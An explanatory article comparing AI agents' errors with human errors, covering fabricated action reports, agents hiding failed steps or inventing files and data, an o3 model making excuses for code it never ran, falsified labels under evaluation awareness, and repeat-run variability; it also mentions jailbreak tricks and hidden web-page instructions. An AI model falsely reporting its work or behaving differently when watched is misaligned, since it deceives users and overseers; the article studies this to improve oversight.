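# How AI agents' errors differ from human errors

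## What does it mean for an agent's error to have no human analogue?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step until it delivers a final answer. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research online, and anyone who hands such work to an agent has to decide how far to rely on the result. Most people decide this using habits they formed by dealing with other people. They double-check a colleague who sounds unsure, and they assume that someone who managed the hard part of a job will manage the easy part. These habits work because human errors follow familiar patterns. A common view holds that the errors of AI systems don't follow those patterns, and that some of them have no human analogue at all. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "analogue" means.

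### How an agent works

For example, an online shop's checkout program might have a bug that applies a discount code twice. A developer tells an agent to fix it, run the tests (short programs that check whether the checkout still computes the right totals) and report back.

The core of the agent is the model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training sets and ordinary use does not change. A company can run many copies of a model at once, called instances, and all instances of one model version share the same weights. The agent in the shop may therefore have the same weights as ten thousand other agents at work that afternoon.

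The model can open a file, such as the one that computes the total, only by writing a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. Software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes a call to edit the file, another to run the tests, and finally a message to the developer. Everything the model works from during the job, including the instruction, file contents, test results and its own earlier output, must fit in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. None of this carries over to the next job unless the scaffold saves it and supplies it again.

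A run is one complete attempt at the job, and the transcript is the log of its messages, tool calls and tool results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run is over. For example, an AI travel agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop example, the agent's final message may be "fixed, all tests pass", but a reader who sees only that message can't tell whether the transcript contains a call to the test tool or whether the code now applies the discount only once.

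Anthropic also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the harness together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused an error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a software agent that leaves a bug in place because a fault in the scaffolding code keeps it from seeing all the error messages in the terminal. From outside, this looks like carelessness. Britain's AI Security Institute has begun to analyse transcripts alongside success rates, partly because bugs sometimes interfere with an agent's ability to solve a test task, in which case the success rate alone would understate what the agent can do.

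### The everyday model of human error

The best-known statement of the view that AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones is a magazine essay, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025). The essay starts with familiar features of human mistakes. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, as most would on calculus problems. The mistakes cluster, so one calculus error makes others likely. Their frequency varies with fatigue and distraction. People also tend to admit ignorance where they make mistakes, and someone who gets calculus wrong will often answer "I don't know" to a question about it.

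Societies have built their safeguards on these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterward. These measures take few resources because they target the points where errors are most likely. Rotating dealers would do little if mistakes were equally likely at every point in a shift and for every dealer.

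Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors do not follow the human pattern. They come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to fail on a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The errors are also not accompanied by ignorance, because the model is just as confident when it is plainly wrong. A manager who wants help with a business problem therefore has to check both that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is".

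Despite its title, the essay describes several model errors that resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a query can change a model's answer drastically, as rewording a poll question can with people. Models favour words that were common in their training data, so they may guess "America" when the right answer is a less familiar place. The essay suggests this may be a version of the human availability heuristic, the habit of going with whatever comes to mind first. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as people do. Many of the tricks that get a model to ignore its makers' rules are ordinary social engineering, such as passing a request off as a joke. Others would not fool a person. For example, one group found that a model would answer a dangerous question when they posed it in pictures made of typed characters.

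The essay supports this contrast with argument and contains no measurements of its own. Its two proposed remedies (models that err in more human ways, and new checks for the errors that remain) assume that the contrast holds. It dates from January 2025 and is about chatbots that answer questions. Its examples are advice to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza, and it does not cover agents that edit files and then report on what they did. The essay is therefore useful as a source of hypotheses about today's agents, but it is not evidence about them.

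The everyday model's account of human error needs some correction too. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. A slip is an action that goes astray from a sound plan, a lapse is forgetting to carry out part of the plan, and a mistake is carrying out a wrong plan as intended. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025), later research on human reliability has widely adopted this classification. The everyday model places errors at the edge of knowledge, but this fits only what Reason calls knowledge-based mistakes, the kind people make in situations that are new to them. Slips happen mostly in familiar surroundings, during well-practised, nearly automatic tasks, and Reason describes absent-mindedness as a drawback of skill. In about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips,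 a strong habit intrudes. Six people died in Wales in 1982 when a bus driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker. He told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus."

That driver was well inside his competence, and no admission of ignorance could have warned anybody. So two of the four regularities fail for a large and sometimes lethal class of human errors. But human errors are still not random, a more general point on which Reason is if anything firmer than the essay. They take recurrent forms, and particular situations keep producing them in different people. British railway studies found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which drivers passed a signal at danger, which suggests that the problem was badly placed signals more than bad drivers. A person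 who knows the situation can often foresee the error, and people lose this foresight if agents really do err without pattern.

### Three ways for two errors to match

Suppose the agent in the shop edits the checkout code and then reports that all tests pass, but its transcript contains no call to the test tool. Does this error have a human analogue?

When an agent says that tests pass without having run them, the error has a human analogue in outward behaviour, because developers have told colleagues the same thing without running the tests. Someone who read only the two messages could not tell which came from the agent.

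It is harder to tell whether the causes match, because even a human error can have several possible causes. James Reason traces an omitted step to any of four stages: the person never planned the step, forgot it, left it out while acting, or failed to notice its absence on a later check. Interruptions are a typical trigger, because someone who returns to a task may believe they had got further than they had and skip a step in good faith. A developer who wrongly reports that "all tests pass" may have made any of these mistakes, or may be lying. The report reads the same in each case, and we can infer even less from it about what happened inside a neural network.

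Errors can also match in what predicts and prevents them. In the shop example, the agent's false report has a close human analogue in behaviour but a poor one in predictors and remedies. Interruptions and fatigue make the developer's omission more likely, and a checklist or a quieter office makes it less likely. Phone calls do not interrupt the agent, and Schneier and Sanders observe that machines do not get tired or frustrated in the way people do, so a break would not help. The agent does leave a complete log, and few employers have anything like that record of a person's work. For a similar bug-fixing task, Anthropic sketches an automatic check that requires, among other things, that the transcript contain a call to the test tool. Some remedies work on both, such as having somebody else rerun the tests. But the cues an experienced manager uses to decide when to do this are cues about people.

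For judging reliability, it matters most to know when an agent is likely to be wrong and what would catch the error. A superficial resemblance to human error can mislead on both points by suggesting the remedy that would work for a person. Understanding the cause still helps, mostly by showing when an observed predictor may stop working because the model or the task has changed. To find causes, Ezell and colleagues adapt the "human factors" methods of fields such as aviation to agent incidents. They trace an incident back through flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, to the circumstances of the task and to choices in training and design. When hidden instructions on a web page induce an agent to send private data to a stranger, the malicious page is one cause and poor input filtering is another, and each calls for a different fix. The method does not require the agent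 to think as a person does.

Measurements have also shown the gap between behaviour and predictors. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They had answers from more than 1,700 people and collected answers from two reasoning models, one at three levels of effort. For each wrong answer, they started from a program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept only the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. Each remaining program is a guess at the wrong rule behind the answer. The method found such a program for about half of the human errors and for 51 to 63 per cent of the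 models' errors.

The recovered errors of people and models look alike. Both groups settled on rules that were too simple, and both often adopted a rule that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the right rule is to colour the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. The most common type of error in both groups was to tie a correct operation to the wrong feature of the picture. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzles. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.63 for the two model set-ups that were more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than chance. The weaker set-ups were easier to tell apart from people, with scores of 0.68 to 0.77.

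But people and models failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the model set-ups. A correlation of 1 would mean that both found the same puzzles hard in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Someone who knew which puzzles people fail would therefore recognise the models' wrong answers but would be bad at predicting which puzzles they would occur on.

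The result has limits. The classifiers used crude counts of operations, and more detailed features might separate the groups. The comparison of error types covers only the 56 puzzles that people and every model set-up got wrong at least once, and nobody knows what caused the errors for which the method found no program. Three of the four set-ups use the same model at different settings, which probably explains part of their agreement. The models answered puzzles without tools, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents, but they are evidence against the idea that machine errors are mostly noise.

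Comparisons between agents and people can overstate or understate the similarity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) draws on the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can pass without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety. Researchers accept both possibilities when they study people, but with language models they almost always use the distinction to explain away success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two resulting mistakes. Anthropomorphism reads human tendencies into a model's output too easily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, here means dismissing an ability because it does not take a human form, or holding models to standards that people would not meet either. This second mistake is easy to overlook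 when studying agents' errors. Comparing an agent with an ideal worker who never skips a test or forgets an instruction will always make the agent look alien.

### Five claims to test

The argument that agents err differently from people now draws on more than the 2025 essay, which doesn't discuss copies of a model or learning and mentions invention only in the form of made-up explanations. Engineers who classify agent failures have added to the list. For example, *TRAIL* (2025) has a category for agents that invent a tool's output or claim abilities they lack. The combined list has five supposed differences.

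1. Agents report actions that they never took.
2. An agent that repeats an identical task under identical conditions can succeed on one run and fail on the next.
3. Instances of the same model repeat the same mistake, where a group of people would make different ones.
4. Agents fail on tasks that people find easy, including some that are much easier than tasks the same agents complete.
5. An agent does not learn from a mistake while it is in use, so a later run can repeat it.

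## Why do agents report actions they never took?

A fabricated action is an agent's claim that it did something the transcript shows it did not do, such as the shop agent's report on tests it never ran. This definition is narrower than the usual complaint that language models make things up, because other kinds of false report have different causes and need different checks.

If the agent writes that the shop's payment library rounds to the nearest cent when it actually rounds down, it has made a false statement of fact but no claim about an action. If it runs the tests, gets three failures and reports that everything passed, it has misread a tool result, but it did run the tests. An agent that cannot reach the shop's order database might write a script that generates plausible orders, add them up and present the total as real sales. Passing off a simulated result as real is the hardest of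 these errors to classify, because the agent did run something, though not what it claims.

Any of these false reports can be a knowing lie, meaning that the agent had the truth available and wrote something else in order to be believed. For example, its private reasoning might read "the tests never ran, but the user wants to hear that they pass" just before it tells the developer that they passed. Anyone with the transcript can spot a fabricated action by checking for the tool call. Showing that it was a lie also requires evidence of intention, which is much harder to get.

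### The o3 test

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce described the best-known case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, which wrote private working text before each answer. The testers gave it no tool for running code and collected more than 1,000 conversations with it. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat.

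In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large prime number. The model supplied one and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 said it had made a mistake copying it from another window. The user asked for the correct number, and o3 replied that it had closed the program and lost the number.

o3 had no tool result to misread here, so it invented the whole action. When it made its excuses, the conversation already contained the claim that a program had run. A model that writes text consistent with what came before would produce such excuses whether or not it aimed to deceive, even though they resemble a person defending a cover story. The 71 transcripts can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for this behaviour.

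### How often agents hide a failed step

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later measured the behaviour in agents that did have tools, some of them broken. The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed. In some tasks the tool for reading files returned an error. In others the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent had no way to download a document the user wanted. The instructions were ordinary requests, and the researchers removed any wording that pressed the agent to produce an answer or warned it against inventing one. They then used another model, GPT-5, to judge whether the agent had told the user about the problem.

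| What went wrong | What the judge counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File-reading tool broken | Failure not reported | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacked the answer | Problem not reported | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | Silent use of the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| No download tool | Failure not reported | 72.1% | 30% to 97.5% |
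| No download tool | Invented file saved as the download | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| Document did not exist | Failure not reported | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
| Document did not exist | Invented file saved as the download | 45.0% | 0% to 70% |

Most of these rates measure how often an agent did not disclose a failure, which is broader than claiming an action it never took. The rows on invented files come closest to measuring fabricated actions. In those cases, the agent wrote a document itself, saved it under the requested name and let the user believe it had downloaded the file. The judge was lenient and counted the agent as honest if the file or the message contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them, so it scored 5 per cent in one setting and zero in the other.

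Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "upward deception", after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They define it using a function Φ that returns 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it does not. Deception occurs when Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(transcript, goal), which means that the task looks successful in the report but not in the transcript. The definition does not require intent, so a high rate on the benchmark does not show that the agents lied.

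Some transcripts come close to showing that the agent knew its report was false. In one medical task, the agent's search printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer benchmark of deception by agents, includes a similar cybersecurity case. The agent correctly noted that its tool calls had failed and that its checks were incomplete, but still misled the user. It had been given an inducement to deceive, and agents deceived more often in that condition than in a neutral one. In both cases the relevant fact was in the agent's context window, so ignorance can't explain the false report, although agents can fail to use information they have.

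The rates in the table come from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misreport ordinary work. Some failures also went unreported because many instructions demanded a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to mention a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from between 87.5 and 95 per cent to between 47.5 and 72.5 per cent. The models therefore still left about half or more of the failures unreported when they were free to mention them.

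*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired workers with four agent set-ups on 16 office tasks. One task was to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet, which the study describes as trivial for people. An agent that could not read the images filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not mention doing so, even in its reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched for reports on the web and risked using different documents without the user's knowledge.

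These agents failed at a point where a person would have had no reason to pretend, and they left few signs of the failure. Wang and colleagues used software to label the steps of each run, and the labels often just repeated the user's instruction. One step was labeled as a script to extract data from five receipts, but the script contained five made-up entries. A supervisor who skimmed such a log would see the expected steps in the expected order. The cases do not show how often the agents fabricated data, or whether any of the hired workers did.

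### Current models

The models in these studies are at least a year old, and developers report large improvements since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims, including claims about actions or checks that never happened. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In a second test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how much of the problem remains, because a fourfold drop could be from 40 per cent to 10 or from 4 per cent to 1.

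In a test closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitoring model to check the results for misconduct. The monitor raised a low-severity flag on 13.6 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 per cent for Sol. These flags cover overclaimed success and overstated confidence, but also other kinds of misconduct, so the share that involved false reports is unknown.

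The same system card includes an outside test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human when questioned later. Apollo warns against drawing strong conclusions from the low rate. In about half of the samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

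Anthropic's models seem to have changed in the same way. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier models that lacked a tool often wrote out calls and results as if a command line or database had responded. Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool. Anthropic also describes Claude Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, but it suggests that fabricating actions is not a fixed property of language models, and that rates from 2025 overstate the problem in the newest ones.

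### Where the false reports come from

Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together. One is a language model's initial training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In those documents, people who wrote "I ran the tests" had usually run them, and an account of a bug fix often ends with passing tests. So when an agent reaches the end of a job, a report of passing tests is a likely continuation even if it never ran any. The transcript in the context window should make the false report less likely, but nothing in text generation forces the report to match the transcript.

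The made-up tool results of earlier Claude models fit this explanation well, since they had the form of a tool's reply though no tool produced them. The effect of answer formats fits too, because a blank space for an answer is likely to be filled. Guo and colleagues also removed all hints about what the missing document contained, and the agents invented files about as often as before, even though they had less to build on. That result fits less easily. The explanation is also hard to test, because almost any plausible false report counts as a likely continuation.

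Later training may also reward a model for looking finished. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees only the final message, or checks only that a spreadsheet exists, a convincing invention scores as well as real work, and an honest "I could not open the file" scores nothing. After many rounds, the model would tend to produce something that looks complete whenever a step fails. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the invented bill data. Guo and colleagues make a similar argument and add that tool failures reach the agent as short lines of text without a penalty, so the agent may treat them as minor glitches and continue.

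The evidence for this cause is indirect. GPT-5 invented far fewer unlabelled files than most models in the study, and Guo and colleagues found in its system card that OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. OpenAI likewise lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons for Astra's better behaviour. Both cases show that training can reduce false reports, but not that a badly chosen reward caused them. To test that, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a grader that checks the transcript and one with a grader that reads only the final message.

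Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a more specific cause for o3's behaviour. The software around o3 deleted the model's private reasoning after each answer. If the user then asked how it had arrived at a number, the model could see the number but not the work behind it. The researchers suspected that training had seldom rewarded the model for saying it no longer had access to its reasoning, so it described a plausible method instead, such as running a program to find a prime. They found false claims of this kind more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models of the time. This fits the hypothesis, but the two families also differed in their training. Deleted reasoning can't explain a false claim in the first answer, or the medical agent that gave a dose right after its search had found none.

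In long jobs the scaffold can remove much more than private reasoning. When the context window is nearly full, many scaffolds have a model summarize the work so far, then delete the earlier messages and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a failure that affected one user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in July 2026. A script was sending a series of queries to an online service. The first two answers had appeared on the screen when the system stopped the script for taking too long, before it could save anything. The summary listed both queries as completed, with their results, although the output file contained no successful results. A new session running a different model version accepted the summary as fact, and so did the user.

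According to the paper, the two queries did run, and the error was treating something that had appeared on a screen as a saved result, so this case is not strictly a fabricated action. One of three related cases from the same two days is closer to fabrication. The agent had referred to a function for looking up words but had never run it on the data, and it later proceeded as though it had. The paper acknowledges that all four cases come from a single heavy user. In the main case, the output file recorded 11 failed queries, and the paper does not explain how a script that stopped before saving could have written them.

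*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) provides better evidence for the same mechanism. It traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent failed because it acted on an entry in a summary. No earlier tool output supported the entry in 22 of these runs, and an earlier output contradicted it in 3. The failures came from only 10 task scenarios, so some are near repeats, but the pattern holds when each combination of scenario and failure type is counted once (15 of 19).

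We can't tell from failed runs how often an unsupported entry is harmless, and perhaps it usually is. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that scores on long tasks barely changed when the scaffold summarised earlier or later. Scores did not consistently improve even when the agent could look up the full history in a file. These results are compatible with the failed runs if most benchmark tasks let an agent recover from a bad summary by rereading its files. A false entry would then do most damage when nobody checks it, as with the two queries.

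### Do people do this too?

People also report work they have not done. In 1992 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned power plants about this in an information notice, *Falsification of Plant Records*. Operators had signed for inspection rounds they never made, and electronic door-lock records showed that they had not entered the rooms. Outwardly, this is the same error as the agent's report of tests it never ran.

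The causes are only partly the same. The operator knows that the round did not happen and wants to avoid effort or blame. Guo and colleagues cite research on organisations in which subordinates hide failures to protect their image or escape punishment. An agent has no job to lose, but if the reward explanation is right, its training created incentives like those in a workplace where managers check the paperwork but never the rooms. Such incentives can have this effect even if the agent has no motive.

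Preventing false reports is more similar for people and agents than their different motives would suggest. The door records exposed the operators because the operators could not write those records themselves, and the tool calls in a transcript can expose an agent's false report in the same way. Clear instructions also help. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, the deception rates fell from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. An employer might try the same with an inspector. The warning signs are less similar. A manager may suspect an inspector who is tired, resentful or behind schedule, while the known warning signs for agents are a broken tool and a form with no place to report problems.

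People can also report things they never did without meaning to deceive. Some patients with severe memory loss, for example from Korsakoff's syndrome, confabulate. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say he spent yesterday at the office, and believe it. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch called this "honest lying". It resembles o3's account of its prime number, because the patient and the model are both asked about a past they can no longer access, and both give a plausible, fluent story. The patient's story often draws on old habits, much as the model's draws on what programmers usually do.

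The causes are only loosely similar, since a brain injury has little in common with software that deletes text. But the comparison shows a weakness in the idea that deleted reasoning explains the false reports. Many people with amnesia don't confabulate and just say they can't remember. Confabulation usually involves further damage, often to frontal parts of the brain that help check whether a memory is real. So missing records alone don't explain why a model invents a story instead of admitting the gap. Something else, perhaps its training, must account for that. The remedies also differ, because a scaffold can keep the model's reasoning and return it with the next question, but nobody can restore a patient's lost memories in this way.

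Healthy people make a milder version of this error, and it may be the closest analogue. Most people have been sure they locked a door when they had only meant to. In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued that memories aren't labeled as perceived or imagined, so people have to infer the source. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. People can confuse the two when an imagined event is unusually vivid or the details of a real one have faded.

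Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger tested this for actions in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998). Participants heard simple instructions such as "break the toothpick". They carried out some of these actions, imagined others and only listened to the rest. In a later session they imagined actions up to five times each. Finally they said which actions they had performed in the first session. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to claim wrongly that they had performed it.

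An agent that treats a function it only mentioned as one it has run makes the same outward error as a person who remembers doing something they only imagined. The causes are also broadly alike, because in both cases a record of something internal is mistaken for a record of an event. An agent has an advantage while it has its full transcript, where a marker separates every tool result from the agent's own text. Johnson and Raye found that human memory lacks this kind of label. Compaction removes the markers and puts plans, guesses and results into the same plain sentences. Repeated imagining has no obvious counterpart in an agent, so what predicts the error in people may not predict it in agents.

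People and agents can check for this error in similar ways. Someone unsure whether they locked the door can go back and try the handle, or look for a detail that only the real event would have left. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes a comparable check for agents. Its method splits a new summary into entries, searches the earlier transcript for tool outputs relevant to each one, and has a model score how well those outputs support the entry before the agent relies on the summary.

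## How much do results differ when the same agent repeats the same task?

Suppose the shop's developer has the same agent try to fix the discount bug five times, starting each time from the same checkout code and the same instruction. The agent might fix the bug on four runs and break the checkout on the fifth. That failure is a random error, because it happens on only some attempts under the same conditions. If all five runs had failed, the error would be systematic. Most users see only one run, so they can't tell whether a failure is random or systematic, or whether a success would happen again.

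### Measuring repeatability

An average success rate doesn't separate consistent errors from random ones either. Suppose two agents each fix, on average, half of a list of 100 bugs. The first always fixes the same 50, while the second has a 50% chance of fixing any bug on each attempt. After one pass, the developer knows which bugs to give the first agent, but can't predict which ones the second will fix next time.

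*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests, introduced a measure that distinguishes these agents. The measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. A task with success rate p contributes p^k to the average. The steady agent's pass^3 is 50 per cent, because it always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest. The coin-flip agent's is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The coin-flip agent does better on pass@3, with 87.5 per cent against the steady agent's 50. Its variation helps a user who can check several attempts and keep a good one, but harms a user who must accept whatever the agent does.

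Researchers don't know an agent's true success rate on a task, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds on four of five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40 per cent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a second measure, outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent solves a given task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. If C is the outcome consistency, two runs on a randomly chosen task both succeed or both fail with probability (1 + C)/2.

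Using few runs inflates consistency scores on average, and low scores are inflated the most. In five runs, an agent can't succeed exactly half the time, so no task can score 0. A task with two or three successes scores 0.04, one with one or four scores 0.36, and one with none or five scores 1. The coin-flip agent gets these scores with probabilities of 20/32, 10/32 and 2/32, so its estimated score averages 0.2 although its true consistency is 0. In general, K runs inflate the score by an average of (1 − C)/K, where C is the true consistency.

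### What repeated runs show

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent attempted each task five times.

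Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Using five runs inflates these scores, and correcting for that gives a range of about 0.44 to 0.84. At the corrected scores, two runs of the same task would end the same way about 72 per cent of the time for the least consistent agent and about 92 per cent for the most consistent.

These figures come from the final version of the study. An early preprint used a formula that scored a task 0 unless every run had the same outcome, so a task solved four times out of five scored 0 instead of the correct 0.36. The preprint's numbers therefore make agents look much more erratic than they were. For the final version, the researchers also blocked three ways agents could have found GAIA's answers or recognised the test, including websites that host copies of the questions with their solutions.

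When the agents repeated a task, the order of their actions varied more than the mix of actions. For each pair of runs, the study compared how often the agent used different types of action, such as searches and file reads. It also counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. On scales where 1 means identical, the agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. A different order can be harmless, and it may help when the usual sequence isn't possible, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

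Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs, though they did not test this. In the tracker's table, the four agents with average success rates of 74 to 80 per cent also have the four highest outcome consistencies. The fifth highest (0.80) belongs to the weakest agent, which succeeds only 16.7 per cent of the time, so most of its consistency comes from failing the same tasks repeatedly. An agent with that success rate cannot have a true consistency below 0.44, however erratic it is, because it fails most tasks most of the time. Outcome consistency therefore removes only some of the influence of accuracy, and a high score is good only when the success rate is also high.

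The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another scaffold might change the results. Some of the variation also came from outside the agent, because web pages change and a language model plays the customer in τ-bench.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with public weights, each in two scaffolds at two settings. Each combination attempted the 500 bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score of a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Researchers usually run such a benchmark once and publish the score, so a new model that appears to beat its predecessor by two or three points may just have had a lucky run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of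 two points.

Results on individual tasks change much more between runs than the spread of a few points in the overall score, because tasks that switch from success to failure are offset by others that switch from failure to success. The table shows this for two of the combinations. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and scaffold | Succeeds on one attempt | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed | Mixed results in five attempts | All five, if every task had the same odds |
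| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 10.3% |

In five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview both succeeded and failed at least once on more than a third of the benchmark's tasks. Its success still depended heavily on the task. If it had had the same 34.4 per cent chance of solving every task, it would have solved only one task in 200 on all five attempts, but it solved about one in six. The results fit an agent that nearly always solves some tasks, nearly always fails others, and is unpredictable on the rest. These models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the share of unpredictable tasks may be different for current agents.

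Whether better models are more consistent depends partly on how consistency is measured. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran models 64 times per question and reported the intraclass correlation, which psychologists use to judge whether a test gives stable results. It is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. The table gives their figures for two models with web search, on GAIA's hardest level and on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The last column shows outcome consistency, calculated from their published variances.

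| Questions | Model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Outcome consistency (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.62 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.64 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o on the hard GAIA questions, but the derived scores show that GPT-5's results on a given question varied more. GPT-4o failed nearly every attempt at nearly every question, so its results hardly varied between attempts. They also hardly varied between questions, which gave it a low intraclass correlation. GPT-5 had a higher intraclass correlation because it dependably solved some questions and dependably failed others. On FRAMES, the more accurate model was less consistent by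 both measures. However, the sample was only 50 questions, and the researchers counted any attempt that took longer than two minutes as a failure, so some of the variation may reflect differences in speed.

### Why identical runs diverge

The most obvious source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

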